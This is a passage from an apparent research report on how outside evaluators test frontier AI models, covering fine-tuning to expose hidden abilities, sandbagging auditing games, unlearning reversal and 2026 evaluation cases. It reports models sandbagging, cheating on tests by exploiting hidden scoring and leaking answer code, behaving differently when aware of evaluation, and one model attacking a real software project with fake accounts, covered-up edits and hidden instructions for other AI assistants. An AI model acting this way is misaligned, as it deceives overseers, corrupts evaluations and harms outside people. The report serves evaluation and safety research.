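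If the experts' curve reached a given score with fewer tokens but ended at the same height as the standard curve, a developer in a hurry could replace most of the experts' work with computing power. If the experts' curve was still clearly higher at 100 million tokens, and the standard curve had leveled off, the experts would have found abilities that a larger token budget was unlikely to reveal.

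The experts should also save a version of their scaffold every few days. Running each version on the test tasks afterwards would show whether most of the improvement came in the first two days or the third week. This experiment would be most informative with a model that works differently from its predecessors, as o1-preview did, because a standard scaffold is most likely to fail with such a model.

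## What fine-tuning and access to a model's internals reveal

A larger token budget or a better scaffold helps a model that is trying to do the task. It may not help much if the model refuses, if safety training has taught it to answer badly on dangerous subjects, or if it is sandbagging. Evaluators who want deeper access argue that weeks of prompting could miss an ability in such a model, while a little fine-tuning would bring it out. Experiments mostly support this argument, but they used models much weaker than today's best, and researchers had deliberately suppressed the abilities being tested.

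### Why an ability can stay hidden

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt isn't, because the prompt supplies the ability. An ability is hidden from testers if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but they don't know which one.

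By this definition, prompting can show that a model has an ability but can never prove that it lacks one. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. With more time, testers can try more prompts and may get a higher score, but they still won't know how far that score is from the model's best.

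Refusals are the easiest obstacle to notice, since the model usually says that it won't help. Unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, is harder to judge because it often only suppresses that knowledge. Sandbagging can look exactly like a lack of ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways it could arise besides a model's own scheming. For example, a dishonest developer could train a model to fail tests, or training against refusals could lead a model to underperform quietly instead of refusing openly.

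With fine-tuning, testers don't have to find the right prompt. They give the model correct answers and adjust its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to make such answers more likely. If the model already has the ability, fine-tuning only has to change when the model uses it, and a few examples may be enough. A few examples would rarely teach a difficult skill from scratch, so a large jump in the score after so little training suggests that the model already had the ability.

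Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) summarizes a 2024 paper in which Stephen Casper and co-authors make the broader argument for access to a model's internals. Black-box tests show how a model behaves, but testers who can look inside may also learn why, which gives them better grounds for calling it safe.

### Models locked with a password

To compare elicitation methods, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they can measure. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password, and judged how much they had recovered by comparing the model's score with its score when given the password.

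| Method | What it recovered | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Nearly all of the ability in programming and mathematics, often most of it from one example | Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples; explaining errors in code stayed well below the hidden level |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | More than the weaker model could do itself | Often far below the hidden level, however many examples |
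| Fine-tuning on one locked subject | Usually most of the ability in the other locked subjects, even if they had different passwords | Training on a subject outside the locked set helped little |
| Reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers | Most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors | Mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a correct answer to reward |

One worked example can't teach a model to program, so these gains almost certainly came from abilities the model already had. But the method depends on having good examples. For a long cyberattack or a step in making a weapon, testers may have no expert solution to train on, or may not want to write one. They could use answers from an older model instead, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues think their results mean we can conclude less from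 such tests.

Their models may also have been unusually easy to unlock, because most learned to hide the ability late in training. The researchers could still unlock very small models trained with the lock from the start, but doing so took two to four times as much data. A naturally hidden ability might also depend on more complicated features of the situation than whether a password is present.

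### The auditing games

In the password experiments, the researchers knew which models had hidden capabilities. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, withheld that information from the testers. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a smaller model on many kinds of tasks, and Oak did so only on hacking tasks. The other three were benign. To make two of them look suspicious, the red team made Baobab use too many double negatives and Maple sometimes switch languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a small model padded to look like a larger one.

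The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internals. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also fine-tune the models. For a team of four, that is about one working week and then half a week, similar to the time outside evaluators often get. The team had developed most of its methods beforehand.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate that it was sandbagging, before fine-tuning | After |
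|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

Before it could fine-tune the models, the blue team judged only Oak correctly. It reported that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. The team's stated probabilities of sandbagging are probably exaggerated, because to win it had to give at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model. Still, its ranking of the models was worse than chance.

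Prompting was especially misleading. The blue team expected a sandbagger to improve a lot with the right prompt, but Cedar improved less than some benign models. Benign models sometimes did better after apparently irrelevant prompts, and the prompts that helped varied by model. More hours of the same work would probably have given the team more false leads.

The blue team exposed Cedar by fine-tuning it. For each test, the team trained Cedar repeatedly on one correct solution by a stronger model, which raised Cedar's scores above the level that its password unlocked. The team ran out of time before it could fine-tune Oak on the hacking tasks, and ended with two correct answers out of five. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they think would have convinced the team. The blue team therefore needed a few more days as well as access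 to fine-tuning.

The training also raised some scores that nobody had suppressed. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the team still believed it was sandbagging. Oak gained 35 points, far more than the 13 its password unlocked, so some of the gain was probably new learning. This makes fine-tuning a poor way to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. This is less of a problem for a developer choosing safeguards, who mainly needs to avoid underestimating the model. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training in their tests for now, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

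Other kinds of training did worse. Training the models not to refuse brought out none of the hidden ability. Training on one test and measuring on another worked on Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but it can fail on a model that sandbags selectively. These results come only from two sandbaggers built on the same base model, and from tests with clear right answers. A real sandbagger that reasons about what it is doing might be easier to catch, though models may also learn to resist training meant to draw out their abilities.

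### Undoing unlearning

Che and colleagues tested whether unlearning removes dangerous knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, producing 65 versions. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the model's weights or its activations, the internal signals it produces as it runs.

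The original model answered 70% of a set of biology questions correctly. After the most successful unlearning method, it answered 26%, about what guessing would score. The best prompt attack raised that to 28%, recovering about 5% of the lost performance, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, recovering about 91%. A tester who could only use prompts would have thought the unlearning had worked.

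The gap was smaller for some methods, but on 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. On 60 models, fine-tuning also matched or beat a private UK AISI prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen. No fine-tuning run needed more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The tampering attacks also took less computing power than the best prompt attacks.

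Some of the training data was biology papers, so fine-tuning may have taught the models a little as well as reversing the unlearning, but it is unlikely to have taught them most of a field in so few steps. The one unlearning method that held up fairly well against fine-tuning also damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently.

These results apply most directly to models that anyone can download and change. They could also matter for closed models, because someone may discover a prompt after release that works better than any the testers tried. Che and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate, one that errs on the high side, of what such a prompt could achieve. The evidence is still thin, because all the models came from one small original.

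### What the internals add

Testers can sometimes use a model's activations to check whether it is hiding something, without training the model. In the auditing games, the blue team trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell honest statements from dishonest ones using the model's activations. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. The blue team had no good way to tell that the probes were right about Cedar, and didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

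A newer approach tries to find the parts of a model that hide its abilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a locked model's internal activity when it answers normally and does badly with its activity when the researchers write the beginning of its answer, which partly restores the hidden ability. The differences point to attention heads (components that carry information between parts of a text) that may be involved in the hiding. Testers need neither the password nor correct solutions, which could make the method useful where demonstrations are hard to get. The researchers also use a tougher kind of locked model, whose training changes both its internal representations and its answers when the password is missing.

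Reading only a frontier model's chain of thought can miss most of its evaluation awareness, meaning its awareness of being in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the evaluation group AVERI, cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's written reasoning showed this awareness 0.8% of the time, while its internals showed unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time.

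In a project with OpenAI, Apollo also edited o3's reasoning to test whether such thoughts change the model's behavior. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the share of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access doesn't allow this kind of editing. However, these experiments concern what a model tends to do and don't show that frontier models are hiding dangerous skills.

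### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Developers have the strongest reason to test fine-tuned versions of a model when they are about to release its weights, because anyone can then fine-tune it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

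They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that o3 had inserted for the model to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though it had received extra training on that task. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing.

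The hacking scores hardly changed. The model had never refused those tasks, and browsing rarely helped. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach too soon. Without hints, it solved none of the simulated networks. Other techniques, such as training on successful attempts by a stronger model or choosing the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four points.

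The fine-tuned model did worse on almost every test than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could do, because their training data was limited and their scaffolds simple.

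Few outside evaluators have the money to repeat this work or access to OpenAI's training software. OpenAI instead asked METR and others to review the method. METR saw an early draft, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini (METR, 2025). It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and its review did not cover the merits of releasing the weights.

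METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight, perhaps because it considered one only partly addressed. The review led OpenAI to make several improvements, including correcting a version of the protocol test that had overstated performance. OpenAI also added the training data with deliberate errors after METR asked for practice closer to that test. The protocol test mattered most because o3 had already passed the expert baseline on the other three biology tests.

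METR did not get a clear answer about what score would have counted as High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. So METR could check how hard OpenAI had tried to raise the scores, but not whether the scores supported OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI also had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential.

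In a few weeks, outside reviewers can probably learn more by reviewing the developer's fine-tuning than by attempting their own. Because the reviewers don't run the model, this works only if the developer has done the fine-tuning well and reports it honestly.

### When a version without refusals may be enough

Most people who use a closed model can't change its weights. If only fine-tuning can bring out a dangerous ability, a criminal who can only send prompts may never reach it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that fine-tuning access is especially valuable when users can modify the model, because its weights are public or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. For other models, testers may learn most of what they need from a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained or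 adjusted not to refuse.

OpenAI's experiment gives this argument some support. Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals, and fine-tuning added little in hacking, where there were no refusals to remove. Developers already test models with their refusals removed. Anthropic had a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 try to run a harmful influence campaign, which the normal model refuses to do. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one on its own, which Anthropic could not have learned from the normal model's refusals.

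Reading the chain of thought can also help testers tell whether a model couldn't do a task or held back. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of one such check. Another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts from Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only version, and looked for refusals, deliberate mistakes or signs that the model had considered either. A check like this takes little staff time and fits easily into a short testing period.

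This argument is strong for misuse by ordinary customers. It is weaker if someone steals the weights, because a thief can fine-tune the model as easily as the developer can. Even without a theft, similar abilities may soon be available in open-weight models, which *TamperBench* (2026) estimates are only several months behind closed ones. The paper also notes that cheap methods have made it easier to remove a model's safeguards.

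It is weaker still if the model itself is the threat. A sandbagging model could start using its hidden abilities once it believed the tests were over, without a customer unlocking them. Testing a helpful-only version might not reveal those abilities, since training against refusals left both sandbaggers' abilities hidden in the auditing games. Reading the chain of thought would help only if the model wrote down what it was doing.

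METR has so far been somewhat reassured by how openly recent models misbehave. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it thought OpenAI would probably also have noticed more serious misalignment, partly because the company avoids training on the chain of thought in ways that would teach the model to hide its intentions. But METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation, however long, could not check whether they had without deep access to the company's systems.

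### What outside evaluators get in 2026

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that developers often limited outside evaluators to black-box access. The researchers count access to helpful-only versions and raw chains of thought as black-box, because testers still see only what the model writes. Developers can therefore give evaluators much better access without letting them run any of the experiments that exposed Cedar or reversed the unlearning.

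In June, for example, OpenAI gave METR GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chains of thought, a version of the model without refusals, a guide to setting up Codex, and updated answers to questions about the company's risks. METR's list of what it received includes neither fine-tuning nor activations. UK AISI had grey-box access to the same model, but the extra information that OpenAI described was about its safeguards.

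Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get, at minimum, fine-tuning access, raw chains of thought, versions of the model with fewer safeguards and, where relevant, activations. It also wants them to have any tools the developer's own testers use to make a model less aware that it is being tested, such as those Anthropic used on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Some of OpenAI's embedded assessors, including Goodfire, are due to get deeper access.

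Developers have real security reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model may learn how to defeat its safeguards, and some internal signals can reveal details of its design. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage much of this risk by having evaluators work through a controlled connection that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

Until outsiders have that access, a developer could do the simplest version of the work itself by fine-tuning its helpful-only model on a few correct solutions to each dangerous-capability test and reporting the scores before and after. Outsiders could choose some of the solutions and read the transcripts. If the scores rarely rose by much, the developer would have good evidence that prompting had been enough. If they often rose sharply, more days of black-box testing would be a poor substitute for letting evaluators fine-tune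 the model themselves.

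## Threats and behaviours that existing test suites do not cover

Fine-tuning can bring out a hidden ability only if testers have a task that calls for it. Automated test suites are similarly limited to what somebody thought to measure and found a way to score. In 2026, some of the tasks in these suites became too easy for frontier models, and the models cheated on others and did harmful things that no test scored. More days of testing would have helped with some of these problems, but usually less than better tasks or better information would have.

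### Three estimates from one set of runs

METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought and a version without refusals, but it still couldn't establish how long a task the model can complete, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

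A run like this leaves open whether the model could have done the task honestly. METR normally counts it as a failure, which is too harsh if the model was able to do the task and took a shortcut. Counting it as a success is too generous if the model cheated because it was stuck. METR also tried dropping these runs altogether:

| Cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
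| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; the estimate is far outside the suite's reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

The estimates are so far apart because METR turns runs into a time horizon by fitting a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. If *t* is the number of hours a person needs for the task and *p* is the model's success rate, then ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*), where *a* is the log-odds on a one-hour task and *b* is the drop per doubling. Setting *p* to 50% gives a time horizon of 2^(*a*/*b*) hours. Because *a*/*b* is an exponent, a slightly flatter curve (a smaller *b*) gives a much longer time horizon.

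Take an invented model that succeeds honestly in 90% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, so that *a* is about 2.2. It also makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, with 8 honest successes, 5 honest failures and 7 runs in which it cheats. A curve through those two points gives:

| Cheating runs | Success rate at 16 hours | *b* | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 8 of 20, or 40% | 0.65 | About 10 hours |
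| Dropped | 8 of 13, or 62% | 0.43 | About 34 hours |
| Counted as successes | 15 of 20, or 75% | 0.27 | 256 hours |

Seven runs are enough to change the result about 25-fold. The 256-hour figure is also an extrapolation, since the model never attempted anything longer than 16 hours.

Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that do the most to determine the far end of the curve. The remaining runs may also be atypical, because a model might cheat mostly when honest work is going badly.

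### What METR could still conclude

METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore thought that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This inference seems reasonable, but it depends on the developer's data, and a trend is least useful for ruling out a sudden jump.

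With more days, METR could have closed the loopholes, reworded the instructions and rerun the affected tasks. It thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so these changes would probably have brought the three estimates closer together. But even the lowest estimate has an interval that reaches 40 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people from a few minutes to a full day, so METR would still have needed longer tasks.

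Deeper access would not have helped much with this number. Reading the chain of thought can help testers catch a model cheating, but they can't learn from it how an honest attempt would have ended. The version of the model without refusals didn't help either, because refusals weren't the problem.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR had already extended its suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This made the results for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR still called the intervals very wide, and in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) it concluded that it had to build much longer tasks.

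Model capabilities have outpaced some existing tests. The Decoder gives METR's time-horizon result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", a lower bound that leaves the model's actual limit unknown. METR's time-horizons page had last logged an update on May 8 when Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* drew on it on October 6. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

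Long tasks are slow to make because someone has to time people doing them. If three people each did 30 forty-hour tasks, they would spend 3,600 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. The tasks also need scoring that a model can't easily trick. Evaluators can do all of this before they get access to a new model, so they need more preparation time and money, and a longer evaluation window would hardly help.

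UK AISI had a similar problem with hacking tests. No model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Safety News*, a newer checkpoint finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts the next month.

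UK AISI could conclude from this that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms. Ten more attempts on the same range would not have settled this question. UK AISI expected that ranges without defenders would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and planned new ones with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

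A model's failure can be uninformative if the task is poorly matched to the question. In the original tests, Mythos Preview did not complete the simulated attack on an industrial control system because it got stuck in the part of the network that runs ordinary office technology. UK AISI therefore learned little about whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

When a test suite becomes too easy, human judgment tends to replace it. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and noted that models had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, scoring too close to the top for the tests to be useful. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about Opus 4.6's capabilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. A survey is quick and may capture things that a benchmark misses, but the views of 16 people who work for the developer are a weak basis for a safety decision, and outsiders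 can't rerun the survey.

### Ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) wanted to assess whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. For the evaluation, published on September 22, 2026, METR had access to the model over 10 business days and used five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a set of conceptual arguments to test the model's reasoning.

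A speedrun has no maximum score, so it is less likely than a pass-or-fail task to become too easy for models. But a faster training run is hard to translate into the speed of a whole company's research. No task could answer METR's question about the past, since the answer depends on what happened inside Anthropic. The evaluation did not assess the model's alignment or whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

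METR (2026) relied even more on the developer in its assessment of Mythos 5.1 that month. It used mainly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and supplemented this with its own tests, again over 10 business days. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its speedrun performance and what Anthropic had shared. By the time this summary came out in November, METR was referring readers to its later assessment of Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information. METR apparently found that information more useful for questions about AI research than another round of the same tasks.

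### The attack that nobody was testing for

In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In each run, the model had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. As was standard in its hacking tests at the time, UK AISI gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, spread over 10 runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organizations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run, and Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17 in 9 of its 43 runs.

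In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created fake accounts to press one of them to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. A human maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

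The range was meant to measure whether a model could solve the challenge, so its score did not cover what the model did to other people along the way. UK AISI discovered these actions because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut everything down within an hour, but the unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier.

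UK AISI attributes the behaviour mostly to how it prepared the tests. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible without going out of bounds, but the model also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. It also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

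More days of testing would not have helped much. If every run had the same 9-in-43 chance of an unsanctioned action, ten runs would give testers about a 90% chance of seeing at least one. The attack on the software project happened in only one of the 43 runs, and at that rate they would need about 98 runs for the same chance of seeing it. These figures are rough, partly because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. But testers can do a hundred runs in parallel, so a short testing period would be enough if the test environment allows the behavior and somebody is watching for it.

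### What the replays found

UK AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise, as its reasoning suggested. In a passage quoted by iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model concluded that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the scaffold's summary of the model's earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the situation. A simulator without internet access responded to the model's actions, so nobody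 outside was at risk.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. They then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Quick tests of a model's conduct can miss this. A suite could have asked Mythos 5 the direct questions in minutes, and the model would have answered correctly. Testers had to give it a long, difficult task to see that it didn't act on those answers.

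Of the other six models in the comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked after the kind of edits that led them to say an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The models were also continuing an attack that Mythos 5 had already prepared, which may have made them more likely to go through with it. To check how general the problem was, the researchers built a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models on it. Other models made the same kind of attack there.

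The researchers could read every model's full chain of thought, which was useful but less reassuring than it sounds. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that its target was simulated. For instance, it found a file of instructions for Claude in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers who use AI assistants also have such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

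A monitor that reads such reasoning may accept the excuse. For this reason, Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident at the company. Testers therefore need to check the reasoning against the facts, which requires knowledge of the test environment as well as access to the model's reasoning.

### Good behavior in a test that the model recognizes

UK AISI no longer gives models open internet access by default in its hacking tests. This makes the tests safer, but models may recognize a closed or simulated environment more easily. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust its behavior. They also think Opus 5.5 may have done better than earlier Claude models partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's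 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

Evaluation awareness, which kept Apollo Research from assessing Claude Opus 4.6, casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. Mythos 5 attacked real people after deciding that they were simulated, so an attack in a simulation is a warning even if the model correctly says that nothing is real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such attacks as important evidence. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research, but could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized the evaluation.

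A model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognise tests. Transformer reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI warns in its system card that the model may notice tests less often, or may notice them without writing it down.

A longer testing window would give a model that recognizes the test more time to behave well. More realistic tests might do better. In about 1 in 400 tasks in OpenAI's deployment simulation, which was based on its employees' real coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Access to model internals could also help resolve the disagreement over why Opus 5.5 didn't attack. If testers suppressed its internal signs of evaluation awareness and it still didn't attack, better training would be the more likely explanation.

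### Adding the missing test

Developers can reply that a gap in a suite is temporary, because once somebody has seen a new kind of misbehavior, they can write a test for it and run it quickly on every later model. Anthropic has done something similar. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it broadened its alignment tests to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents. Opus 5.5 also got the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. UK AISI published results from the 100 new scenarios less than three months after discovering its incident, and it can now reuse those scenarios.

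This is a good argument for keeping the final window short when a developer is looking for a problem it already knows about. But UK AISI wrote its scenarios after a model had targeted real people, and the Hugging Face break-in happened before anyone had a test for it. Scenarios modeled on those incidents will be best at catching the same behavior again, and Anthropic acknowledges that its broader testing "still has limits".

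New tests also become less useful over time, as METR's enlarged suite did within months. The new scenarios may soon lose their value too if models learn to recognize them. A developer that relies on quick automated tests therefore has to keep paying people to write new ones and to look for behavior that existing tests don't cover. If it stops, its suites will still finish in a few days, but the scores will become less and less informative about the newest models.

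## Whether people, computing power or access can replace days

Instead of delaying a release to give evaluators more time, a developer can provide more computing power, give them enough notice to bring in more staff, or let them see more of the model and the developer's records. These measures help a lot with work that testers can do in parallel, but much less when each step depends on the result of the one before.

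### Access levels and the 20-day minimum

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues divided what outside evaluators receive into three parts. Model access is what they can do with the model, from sending it prompts to examining its internals. Model information is what the developer tells them about its training data, its own test results, its safeguards and how it will deploy the model. The evaluation time frame is how long they have. The paper combines these into three access levels (AL1 to AL3), which it matches to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice:

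| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, versions without refusals and raw chains of thought | Minimal, such as the system prompt and the topics left out of training | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, adding fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each token | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
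| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

The deepest of these access levels also has the longest testing window, because white-box methods are more experimental and testers have more material to study. No level offers deeper access in exchange for fewer days. Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly provide AL2 today, but they knew of no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

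Charnock and colleagues write that a company that can't offer more days can partly offset this with richer information or deeper model access. A developer could use this argument to defend a short testing window. They also write that the different aspects of access don't appear to be substitutes for one another.

These claims are compatible. Deeper access can speed up a test that testers could have run anyway. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. A tester who asks it 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, but a tester who can see the probability the model gives each answer only has to ask once to get the 70%. Seeing these probabilities saves much less time in a long hacking task, where success depends on hundreds of steps.

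Some tests are barely possible without the right access, however many days the testers have. Charnock and colleagues give the example of backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off. These are very hard to find by prompting, even with the full training data. Testers also need time to use the access they get. In the auditing games, for example, the blue team could fine-tune the models but ran out of time to fine-tune Oak on the hacking tasks.

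Extra information has a similar limit, since evaluators with a week can't read much of it. The most useful information for a short test is probably brief, such as the guide to setting up Codex that OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Charnock and colleagues assume a fixed number of evaluators, so in their paper a longer window also means more hours of expert work. Part of their case for 20 days is therefore a case for more hours, which adding evaluators would also provide. Four people working for five days put in as many hours as one person working for twenty, but whether they could finish the same evaluation depends on how much of it has to be done in sequence.

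### How many repairs fit into a week

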